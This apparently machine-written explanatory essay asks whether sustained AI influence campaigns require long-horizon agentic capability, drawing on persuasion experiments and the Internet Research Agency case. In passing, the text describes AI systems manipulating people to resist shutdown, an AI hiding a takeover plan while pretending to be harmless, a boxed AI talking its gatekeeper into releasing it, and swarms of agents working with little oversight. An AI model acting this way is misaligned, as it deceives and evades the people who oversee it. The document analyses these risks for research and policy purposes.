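# Do sustained AI influence campaigns depend on long-horizon agentic capability?

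## What does the claim say, and what are the two capabilities it links?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly large language models, to change what people believe or do. It varies widely in scale. A chatbot might talk with one voter for ten minutes and make her slightly more supportive of a new tax, while an operation might run several hundred fake identities on social media for two months to swing a referendum on that tax. Good arguments and a convincing tone help in both cases, but the operation also needs a person or system to set a plan, remember what each identity has told to whom, notice which messages aren't working and change the plan.

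Most of the experimental evidence concerns ten-minute chats. One argument in AI safety is that influence becomes dangerous at scale only when skill at persuading people in a chat is combined with the ability to keep an operation going. If that is right, judging how dangerous a persuasive model is also requires knowing how long it can work on its own.

### Persuasion effects and influence campaigns

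A persuasion effect is the change in a stated belief, attitude or act that a message or conversation causes, measured against a control group. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100. Those who discuss it with a model move from 40 to 46 on average, while a control group that discusses something else moves from 40 to 41. The persuasion effect is (46 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 5 points. A single-conversation experiment is a study in which each participant has one conversation and is measured before and after it.

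It matters a good deal whether a study measures beliefs, attitudes or actions. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early survey of the subject, borrows a distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues between an opinion, which is the answer a person usually gives to a set question, and an attitude, which is an inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. Burtell and Woodside think the most dangerous effects come through attitudes, which are closer to action, and they add that a person can seem persuaded and still behave as before. A shift of five points on a rating scale, measured right after a chat, is evidence about opinion.

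The word also does not imply trickery. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, uses one term for both rational and manipulative influence, partly because there may be no clear boundary between them. A selection of true facts, for example, can inform or mislead.

An influence campaign is a coordinated effort, lasting weeks or longer, to change what many people believe or do. Its operators often work through personas, which are invented identities that they or their software maintain across posts and conversations. A campaign's effect is more than the sum of the persuasive effects of its individual posts. Burtell and Woodside describe astroturfing, in which paid or automated accounts post so much that a view looks more popular than it is. People tend to conform to those around them, so this false impression can shift opinion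 even if no single post would persuade a reader on its own.

### Long-horizon agentic capability

Long-horizon agentic capability is the ability of an AI system to pursue a goal through many dependent steps with little human help. Because the steps depend on one another, an unrepaired mistake in one can make the whole task fail. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot repair mistakes will complete a chain of ten steps about 90 per cent of the time, but a chain of a hundred only about 37 per cent of the time. Real agents can sometimes catch their own errors, and doing so is part of the capability.

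Researchers usually measure long-horizon agentic capability by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

A two-month campaign does not necessarily need a model with a two-month time horizon. An imaginary operation with 300 personas, each needing ten minutes of attention a day for sixty days, would take 3,000 hours of work. A model with a one-hour time horizon could do nearly all of it, provided that staff divided the work into small pieces and assigned them each morning. A long horizon is needed for decisions that connect those pieces, such as deciding in week five, based on the previous four weeks, to drop a theme, retire some personas and move the rest to another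 platform. The dispute depends partly on how much of this coordination people can do themselves, and at what cost.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that dangerous influence depends on agentic capability can mean at least three things. Let *p* be how persuasive an AI system is in a given exchange, *a* its long-horizon agentic capability, *C*(*p*, *a*) what a campaign using the system achieves, and *D* the level of *C* that counts as dangerous.

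1. *Agentic capability helps.* *C* rises as *a* rises.
2. *Agentic capability is the limiting factor.* At the levels that current systems have reached, a further improvement in *a* raises *C* much more than a comparable improvement in *p*.
3. *Agentic capability is necessary.* There is some level of *a* below which *C* stays under *D*, however large *p* becomes.

The claim that long-horizon agentic capability helps sustained influence campaigns needs little argument. It would be odd if memory and planning made no difference to a two-month operation, and someone can accept this while believing that persuasiveness matters far more.

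The limiting-factor claim is about the present, and progress in either capability could make it false. The two capabilities are also hard to compare, because persuasion is measured in points on an attitude scale and agentic capability in hours of time horizon, with no way to convert between them. One way to compare them is by cost, asking whether an operator with another million dollars would get a larger effect by spending it on a more persuasive model or on one that can work more independently.

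The necessity claim is much stronger than the limiting-factor claim because it covers every level of persuasiveness, including levels that no system has reached. One dangerous operation built on a highly persuasive model with little other capability would refute it. Evidence for the limiting-factor claim does not establish the necessity claim, because even if poor planning is what limits campaigns today, a large enough jump in persuasiveness might make up for it.

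### Independent and coupled thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Two thresholds are independent when the level at which each capability becomes dangerous does not depend on the other capability. For example, a model that can talk a bank clerk into a fraudulent transfer during one phone call is dangerous even if it forgets everything when the call ends. Thresholds are coupled when the danger from one capability depends on the level of the other. For example, a model that writes superb referendum posts may do little harm if it muddles its personas within a day, but a lot if it can keep them straight for two months.

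The two thresholds are coupled if the level of persuasiveness *p* at which *C* reaches *D* falls as agentic capability *a* grows, and independent if that level stays the same. The necessity claim is the extreme case, in which no amount of persuasiveness is dangerous until *a* has passed a certain point. Even the helping claim implies a little coupling, so the practical disagreement is about whether the dependence is strong enough that developers should stop setting a danger level for persuasion by itself.

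Earlier work has considered dangerous capabilities both singly and in combination. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists social manipulation among the "crucial capabilities" that could let an AI do great damage without being superhuman in every area, and asks how much of one such capability would be dangerous. He answers that this depends on context, such as the state of the world's defences, and that many combinations of capabilities might be as dangerous as full superintelligence. In *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a scenario on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, the AI relies on communication, social engineering and long-horizon planning together.

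### Who is doing the influencing

This literature covers two kinds of actor. One is a person, party, state or company that uses AI to influence others. The other is an AI system that pursues influence for its own ends, for instance to gain resources or to keep its developers from shutting it down. Burtell and Woodside distinguish the two cases by outcome. In the first, human beliefs might come to depend on the few people who administer the systems, while in the second they might drift towards whatever suits the systems' incentives.

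The necessity claim is much easier to believe about an AI system acting alone than about a government with a propaganda department. Such a government already employs people who can plan over months. It can use a model for persuasion and supply the strategy itself, so a campaign can score high on *C* while the model scores low on *a*. This is the most obvious weakness of the claim as applied to human operators. An AI system acting alone has no such staff. It must do the planning itself or persuade people to do it, and persuading people to do months of useful work is itself a demanding project.

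Some cases fall between the two. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on risks to democracy in Africa, distinguishes human-led campaigns that use generative AI from malicious swarms. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for groups of AI agents with lasting identities, memory and little human oversight. The swarms at the top of the 2026 paper's scale revise their own intermediate objectives. A human chose the original aim, but the more the swarm revises these objectives, the less control that human has over the campaign. The paper treats this as a future possibility, since nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

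AI can also influence people without anyone intending it. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced, after long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, that the model was sentient. Google had not intended this. Burtell and Woodside cite the case and define AI persuasion without reference to intent, as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. The claim about campaigns does not cover accidents like this, though they could matter a great deal if they happened to millions of users.

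### Where the two pictures came from

Part of the disagreement over whether persuasion needs planning comes from authors having different kinds of influence in mind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom shaped early thinking on the subject with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, he named six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world, including strategizing and social manipulation. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom described how a confined AI might persuade its gatekeeper in conversation to let it out, and how a power with an overwhelming technological lead might use a brilliantly designed propaganda campaign to get rival nations to disarm. He could conceive of a system with one superpower and not another, but he thought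 that building any of them was probably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general machine intelligence. On that view, a superhuman persuader is unlikely to arrive long before a capable planner. His takeover scenario also depends on a long-term plan, which the AI prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, took the opposite view in *Persuasion Tools*, a GPT-3-era essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk. He wrote that persuasion "is not an AGI-complete problem". His subtitle is a question about AI takeover "without takeoff or agency", and most of his examples are tools that people use: audience analysis software, feeds that select the news, chatbots, and coaching software that tells a human persuader what to say next. He expected these tools to improve by learning from millions of conversations, and he thought small gains would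 matter, such as messages that spread 10 per cent better. He was describing campaign-scale influence in which people and institutions supply the agency. Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and expected public reasoning to worsen only moderately, so the essay describes a way the necessity claim could be false but does not establish that it is.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes made the most explicit case for treating the two capabilities separately. She argued that moderate or even high levels of persuasion need "only short-horizon planning". A developer with $100 million could collect 30 million training examples by paying people $20 an hour to chat with a model for ten minutes at a time and report their opinions. Even if the reward depended on what people thought several days later, she argued, this would be a far easier learning problem than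 acting in the world for months. Influence could also last without any single session having a lasting effect, as long as the model won enough trust that the person came back before the effect wore off.

Barnes described three such systems. Her "highly competent" persuader talks to someone who knows it may be lying, and has an even chance of becoming the source that person trusts most for the next few days. A "companion bot" has an even chance of forming an emotional bond with someone within months, with about as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner. An "assistant bot" earns trust by answering everyday questions and begins filtering the person's news. All three work on one person at a time. The companion and assistant bots operate for as long as a campaign would, but Barnes's scenarios don't require anyone to coordinate personas or outmanoeuvre opponents.

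She gave the highly competent persuader a 15 per cent chance of becoming feasible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning, and each of the bots a 30 per cent chance, but called these "very made-up numbers". Although she was the clearest early advocate of persuasion without planning, she thought any given version would probably not arrive that early. She also held that once AI could plan strategically at a superhuman level, manipulation would be just one of many tools for gaining power.

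Burtell and Woodside, writing two years later, also wrote mainly about conversations, though long-running ones on a mass scale. Their leading example is Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot with 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its makers reported sessions of 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual partner who asks what the user thought of last night's debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates. Millions of such conversations could shift mass opinion quickly and remove nearly all the human labour from political canvassing. They discuss organised campaigns mainly in connection with astroturfing, where they stress how cheap it would become to run large numbers of impersonators but do not ask whether the AI would have to plan.

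The best-known statement of the persuasion-first view, and also the vaguest, is a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On 25 October 2023 he wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*), and that this might lead to strange outcomes. He did not elaborate on those outcomes, as Fox News noted the following week in *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure*. Altman predicted which capability would arrive first, without specifying whether the persuasion would take place in a conversation or a campaign. His prediction also leaves open whether superhuman persuasion depends on long-horizon planning, because a system could become a competent long-horizon agent well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. By October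 2025 his concern had moved further from deliberate campaigns. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

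## What do single-conversation persuasion experiments measure?

In 2021 Barnes had to guess how persuasive a chatbot might become. Researchers now measure this, mostly in randomised single-conversation experiments. Several teams have found effects, often large ones. How much we can infer from them about a two-month campaign depends on the experimental conditions.

### The standard design

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited UK adults through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Participants passed a short writing test, read a consent form warning that the study might involve an AI, and gave demographic details. Software then assigned each person a political issue at random. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their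 view in writing. The treatment group then exchanged text messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. They had to complete two turns and could continue to ten; the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Everyone then rated the same statements again.

The control group shows how far ratings would have moved anyway, so its task matters. In many studies, the control group chats with a model about something harmless. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), which compares the influence of six models with the opinion shifts in organised citizen discussions, that topic was travel. In an experiment on spoken conversations about feminism in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), the control group instead recorded short statements of their own views. That comparison also removes any change that comes from thinking the subject through aloud.

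Suppose 1,000 people are randomly split into two groups of 500 and rate a proposal to ban petrol cars. The treatment group averages 48 before the chat and 58.5 after it. The control group averages 49 and then 50.5. Subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's, as in the previous section, gives (58.5 − 48) − (50.5 − 49) = 9 points. Published studies usually compare the final ratings and adjust for the starting ones, which gives nearly the same answer. If people who start one point higher tend to finish 0.9 points higher, the adjusted effect is (58.5 − 50.5) + 0.9 = 8.9 points. Because the split was random, the conversation with the persuasive model caused the difference, apart from sampling error.

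A nine-point effect is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved nine points, or 18 per cent of people might have moved fifty points while the rest stayed put. The difference would matter to a campaign that needs a majority on polling day.

In an influential early use of the method, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used a chatbot to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, *Science*, 2024). Later experiments have mostly focused on politics, with many more models and participants.

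### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues and reports 76,977 participants. In the average condition, a chat moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

Bigger models were modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with an extra 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison.

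The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies and the second model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already post-trained extensively gained much less, about 0.6 points on average. The method resembles the short-horizon training that Barnes had in mind. It improves the next reply and doesn't require the system to plan beyond the end of the chat, so the result supports her view that persuasiveness can grow without long-horizon planning, at least within a nine-minute conversation.

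Personalisation, whether by giving a model information about the participant's views and background or by training it on such information, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped much more. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The claims did not have to be true, and the settings that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. With the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. However, telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

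GPT-4o was also 41 per cent more persuasive in a back-and-forth conversation than in a 200-word text, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The study of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 was larger and better placed to detect a difference of three points, so its result on conversation probably deserves more weight. Both teams found little benefit from tailoring.

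*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) offers another reason to doubt that success in a chat requires much planning. "Planning theory of mind" means working out what someone knows and wants in order to decide how to influence them. In one of the paper's experiments, human targets received assigned likes and dislikes and partial information about some proposals, so a persuader could gain by finding out what a target cared about and what information they lacked. The paper concludes that models can persuade without this kind of reasoning.

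Most of these experiments concern policies, about which many people have no firm view. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), applied the design to elections. Participants in the United States rated Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 and said how likely they were to vote. They then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates and, according to Polskie Radio, answered the same survey again. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

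The team ran a similar experiment with more than 1,500 Canadians in the week before the April 2025 federal election. The effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States, and it fell by more than half when the model could not use facts. The researchers also found larger effects among about 2,100 participants in Poland. The size of the effect therefore varies a good deal with the choice voters face, even when the basic design is the same.

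Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether chatbots are more persuasive than ordinary political advertising. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with persuasive videos, including real campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 10,417 people. They found no sign that the chatbots were more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on two issues and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the studies also used different issues. The choice of issue can affect the results, since the models in the benchmark moved people more when arguing for a policy than against it.

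### Experts, donations and petitions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. They randomly matched people with an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. Some participants returned for further sessions, but within each study they discussed a different issue each time. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

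All the human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople had finished in roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour.

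| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 3 hours of live practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues known 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

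The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate study in which the AI did slightly better, so the last row does not add up exactly as the others do. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The unrestricted AI would send nearly 1,800 words in a typical six-turn chat. Paid participants have a reason to read them all, but people who get the same messages from a stranger online may not.

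In a further experiment, 18 canvassers from the same firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. After a chat of about ten minutes, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, but a typed chat with pasting disabled may not have suited their skills. The result shows that a conversation can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when only £1 is at stake.

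In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a more political action. They used AI models to try to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

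The models and prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The team found no significant correlation between the two effects in either study. Of the eight strategies in the second study, giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective at changing attitudes and the least effective at producing signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. With only eight strategies, all of which produced many signatures, the second study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a campaign that wanted signatures or turnout could not safely choose its model by attitude scores.

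### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found a more persistent effect. Their chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale over five weeks, and the effect of their comparison video faded at about the same rate.

The longest follow-up, which Hackenburg and colleagues ran in September 2026, came five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, the effect on donations was no longer detectable when participants received a new £1 bonus four and a half months later.

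Participants in before-and-after experiments may give the answer they think the researchers want, but as the authors note, it is hard to explain the small effect that remained after months that way. How much the decay matters to a campaign depends on timing. A chat two days before a vote does not have to work for long, but an effort to change opinion over a year would have to reach people again or accept that most of the effect will disappear.

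### What the experiment supplies

Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller between receiving a message and accepting it. Persuasion experiments measure acceptance, after the researchers have ensured that people receive the message. They supply several other things that a campaign may have to obtain for itself:

- Attention. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, participants earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a check on engagement.
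- A willing listener. Everyone in these experiments had signed up for a study. In the election experiments, according to Nature Asia, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them.
- A suitable topic. For their first round of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate support in 2025, so that opinion had room to move either way. In 2026 they let the debaters choose the positions they expected to argue best.
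- No rival messages. For the length of the chat, nobody answers the model's claims or attacks its motives.
- No risk of detection. The researchers own or rent the platform, so no moderator closes the persuader's account.
- No need for a second meeting. The model only has to keep track of one short chat, and the researchers find the participants again for any follow-up.

Participants in the 2025 study could have stopped after two turns and still collected their fee, but they continued for seven on average, so payment does not explain all of their attention. However, they had come to the site to do paid tasks, unlike people scrolling through social media. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot even two messages.

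Researchers usually assign people and issues at random, whereas a campaign can concentrate on the people most likely to respond. The petition results suggest that people who already agree but have not acted would be good first targets. Finding them takes data and some trial and error, but not necessarily a model that can work for weeks without supervision.

Rival messages are harder for a campaign to avoid. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation. People found the model less convincing if they thought it was politically biased. A campaign's opponents would have good reason to encourage that suspicion, and weeks to do it. The long follow-ups capture some of the effect of competing messages, because participants returned to their ordinary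 news and conversations, but nobody was trying to undo what the chatbot had told them.

Detection by readers is a separate problem from detection by platforms. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot claim to be human in some conversations and identify itself as an AI in others, and its effect was almost identical. It may therefore not matter much if readers realise they are talking to a machine. But a platform that realises this can close the account, which prevents it from sending any more messages, however persuasive they would have been.

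Who runs a campaign determines how many of these conditions it must create for itself. The owner of a popular chatbot controls the platform and already has willing users who come back on their own, often with questions about politics. Its position is fairly close to that of the experimenters. A covert network of personas starts with none of these advantages. It can buy some attention, but it must answer rivals, stay online and keep up contact for as long as the campaign lasts. Single-conversation experiments don't test whether a model can do these things.

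These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the value of long-horizon agentic capability. They measure something close to *p*, persuasiveness in a given exchange, and differences in *a*, agentic capability, can barely affect the result. Being able to run a campaign for a month does not improve a model's result in a nine-minute chat. So the modest gains from larger models in the 2025 study do not show how much a more capable agent would add to a campaign.

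### Why the effect per conversation still matters

The artificial setting also makes the results trustworthy. In a real campaign, people who talk to a chatbot may already lean toward its position, and news, friends and the other side's advertisements also affect their opinions. If support rises, it is hard to tell how much of the rise the chatbot caused. Random assignment isolates the effect of a single conversation. It also allows a fair comparison between the AI and the debaters, because both argued about the same issues with participants from the same pool.

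Any estimate of what a campaign of conversations could achieve also needs the effect per conversation. A simple estimate of the average shift across a target audience is

*r* × *e* × *s*,

where *r* is the share of the audience that has the conversation, *e* is the immediate effect on those people, and *s* is the share of that effect that survives until it matters. If one per cent of an audience talks to a chatbot, the immediate effect is 10 points and 40 per cent of it survives, the audience moves by 0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04 points on average. A model as persuasive as the best combinations in the 2025 study would raise that to about 0.06. Reaching thirty per cent of the audience with the original model would raise it to 1.2.

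The political scientist Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its effect on each of them, so reach often accounts for most of the difference between a successful campaign and a failed one. Persuasiveness still matters. If two rival campaigns have the same reach, the one with the more persuasive model has the advantage, and no amount of reach will help if *e* is zero.

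The value of *e* from an experiment will usually need to be reduced as well, because people are less attentive outside a study. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of their video's effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the guesses ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. These are opinions about videos, and nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots based on real campaigns.

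The formula also treats each conversation as a separate event. It leaves out the false impression of popularity that many personas can create together, and any effect that builds up over repeated contact with the same person. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. The 2026 follow-up could not test this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

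## What does a real influence campaign consist of, and which parts has AI taken over?

The experiments in the previous section start with a participant who is already reading, but a campaign has to find readers and keep their trust for months. Much of that work is closer to office administration than to persuasion.

People used to do nearly all the work of an influence campaign. The best-documented campaign of that period is Russia's, around the 2016 American presidential election. Comparing it with operations that AI developers have caught more recently shows which tasks AI now does and whether those tasks require long-horizon agentic capability.

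### Eight functions

A covert campaign has roughly eight functions. The durations below assume one that lasts a year or two.

| Function | How long it runs | What the operator must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Weeks at the start, then a review every few months | The goal, the reasons for it and what has already failed |
| Studying audiences | Months before the first post, then throughout | Who the groups are, what they care about and which contacts proved useful |
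| Building identities | Weeks or months for each persona | Each persona's biography, voice, past statements and acquaintances |
| Producing content | Minutes or hours per item, every day | Current themes and what each persona has already posted |
| Distributing it | Every day, with peaks around events | Which accounts and outlets carry what, and when |
| Watching the response | Hours after each post, and months for trends | Earlier figures to compare with |
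| Adjusting | Days for a message, months for a strategy | What the team tried, what followed and why it changed course |
| Avoiding exposure | From the first preparations until after the campaign ends | Every link that could connect the accounts to the operator |

Content production is easy to divide among many workers, while adjusting the strategy depends on knowing what the campaign has already tried. Avoiding exposure falls somewhere in between, because the daily precautions are routine, but one careless link between two accounts can expose a campaign that has followed them for a year.

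### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. Much of the public detail about how it worked comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, a February 2018 indictment. The details drawn from it below are prosecutors' allegations.

The agency employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. By July 2016, more than eighty employees worked on the "translator project", which targeted the United States. By that September, the wider programme, which also targeted Russians and people in other countries, had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million.

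The agency began studying the American audience more than two years before the vote. In 2014, its staff started tracking the size and activity of political groups on social media, and two employees spent about three weeks travelling through at least nine states to gather intelligence. In an online exchange that began around June 2016, someone from a Texas grassroots group advised the agency's staff to concentrate on "purple states", where either party could win, and they used the phrase in directing their work from then on.

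Employees known as specialists wrote the posts. They worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and had lists of US holidays. Supervisors checked whether the posts looked authentic, gave the specialists feedback, and issued guidance on how many accounts to run and which should amplify the others. In September 2016, a reviewer criticised the specialist who ran a Facebook group called Secured Borders for writing too few posts against Hillary Clinton.

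The agency also had to remember its dealings with real people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that the agency kept a list of more than 100 Americans whom its staff had approached through personas, with their contact details, a summary of their political views and what the staff had asked each of them to do. For rallies in Florida that August, the agency paid one person to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. If the staff running a persona had forgotten such an arrangement halfway through, they would have lost a helper and might have aroused suspicion.

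The agency kept concealing its work after the election. Its funder had paid it through about fourteen bank accounts in the names of affiliated companies, and its IT department had used servers in the United States to hide where staff were. When Facebook disclosed the Russian advertising in September 2017, employees began destroying evidence.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied what the campaign achieved on Twitter. They surveyed 1,496 American users in April 2016 and again shortly before the election, obtained a record of how they voted, and matched the answers with the posts in each person's feed. They counted a person as exposed to a post if it appeared in the feed, whether or not the person read it.

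Exposure was wide but extremely uneven. The researchers roughly estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feed in the eight months before the vote. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of all exposures, and ten per cent for 98 per cent. Strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents. In the last month, the average feed contained about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

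Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their view of how polarised the candidates were, or their votes. Exposure was associated with an estimated fall of 0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. The study was observational, so it can't establish cause. Small effects also remain possible, because for 17 of the 18 attitude measures the researchers could rule out only relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which would be five points on a measure with a standard deviation of 25. The study didn't cover the agency's work on Facebook and Instagram, or Russian military intelligence's theft and release of Democratic Party emails.

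This result suggests that good planning alone doesn't make a campaign dangerous. The agency had human planners, records going back years and managers who corrected the work as it went along, yet it had no detectable effect on Twitter users' attitudes. The limiting-factor claim is still consistent with this result, because it concerns current AI systems, which may coordinate far less well than a company with eighty staff. But something else can hold back an operator that already has competent coordination, and in this case most of the posts went to people who already agreed with them.

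The agency may also have been adjusting to the wrong signal. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) cites former employees who described an obsession with the number of posts and comments produced and the number of likes and retweets received. These counts don't measure whether readers changed their minds, and better memory and more careful planning would not have solved that problem.

### The Breakout Scale

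Outside investigators know even less than the operators about whether a campaign succeeded. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston on the same day, one against an Islamic centre and the other a counter-protest. Fewer than a dozen people came to the first and about 60 to the second, and nobody was hurt. The agency had a little success if it wanted a crowd, but none if it wanted a fight. Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, uses the episode to show how hard it is to judge success without knowing the aim.

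His alternative is to track how far a message spreads, since it has to reach a community before it can change anyone there. A "breakout" occurs when the message spreads organically from the place where the operation planted it into a new community. The scale has six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them.
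3. It appears on several platforms and breaks out on more than one.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or politicians repeat it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

A rating describes an operation at one moment, so the same operation's rating can rise and fall. Nimmo writes that the Internet Research Agency had little organic breakout in September 2014, breakouts with policy impact in late 2016, and no breakout at all in November 2018. The agency reached the top of the scale in about the same period for which Eady and colleagues found no shift in Twitter users' attitudes. Both findings can be right, because an operation can get the attention of journalists and officials without changing voters' minds. Nimmo says that a breakout indicates potential impact, which may never become actual impact.

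The scale can also make an operation look less harmful than it is. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that some operations work by building relationships or joining a community, so they don't need wide exposure. For example, an operation that spent six months winning the trust of twenty ministerial aides might never leave Category One, even if those aides ended up rewriting a law.

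### Four operations that used Claude

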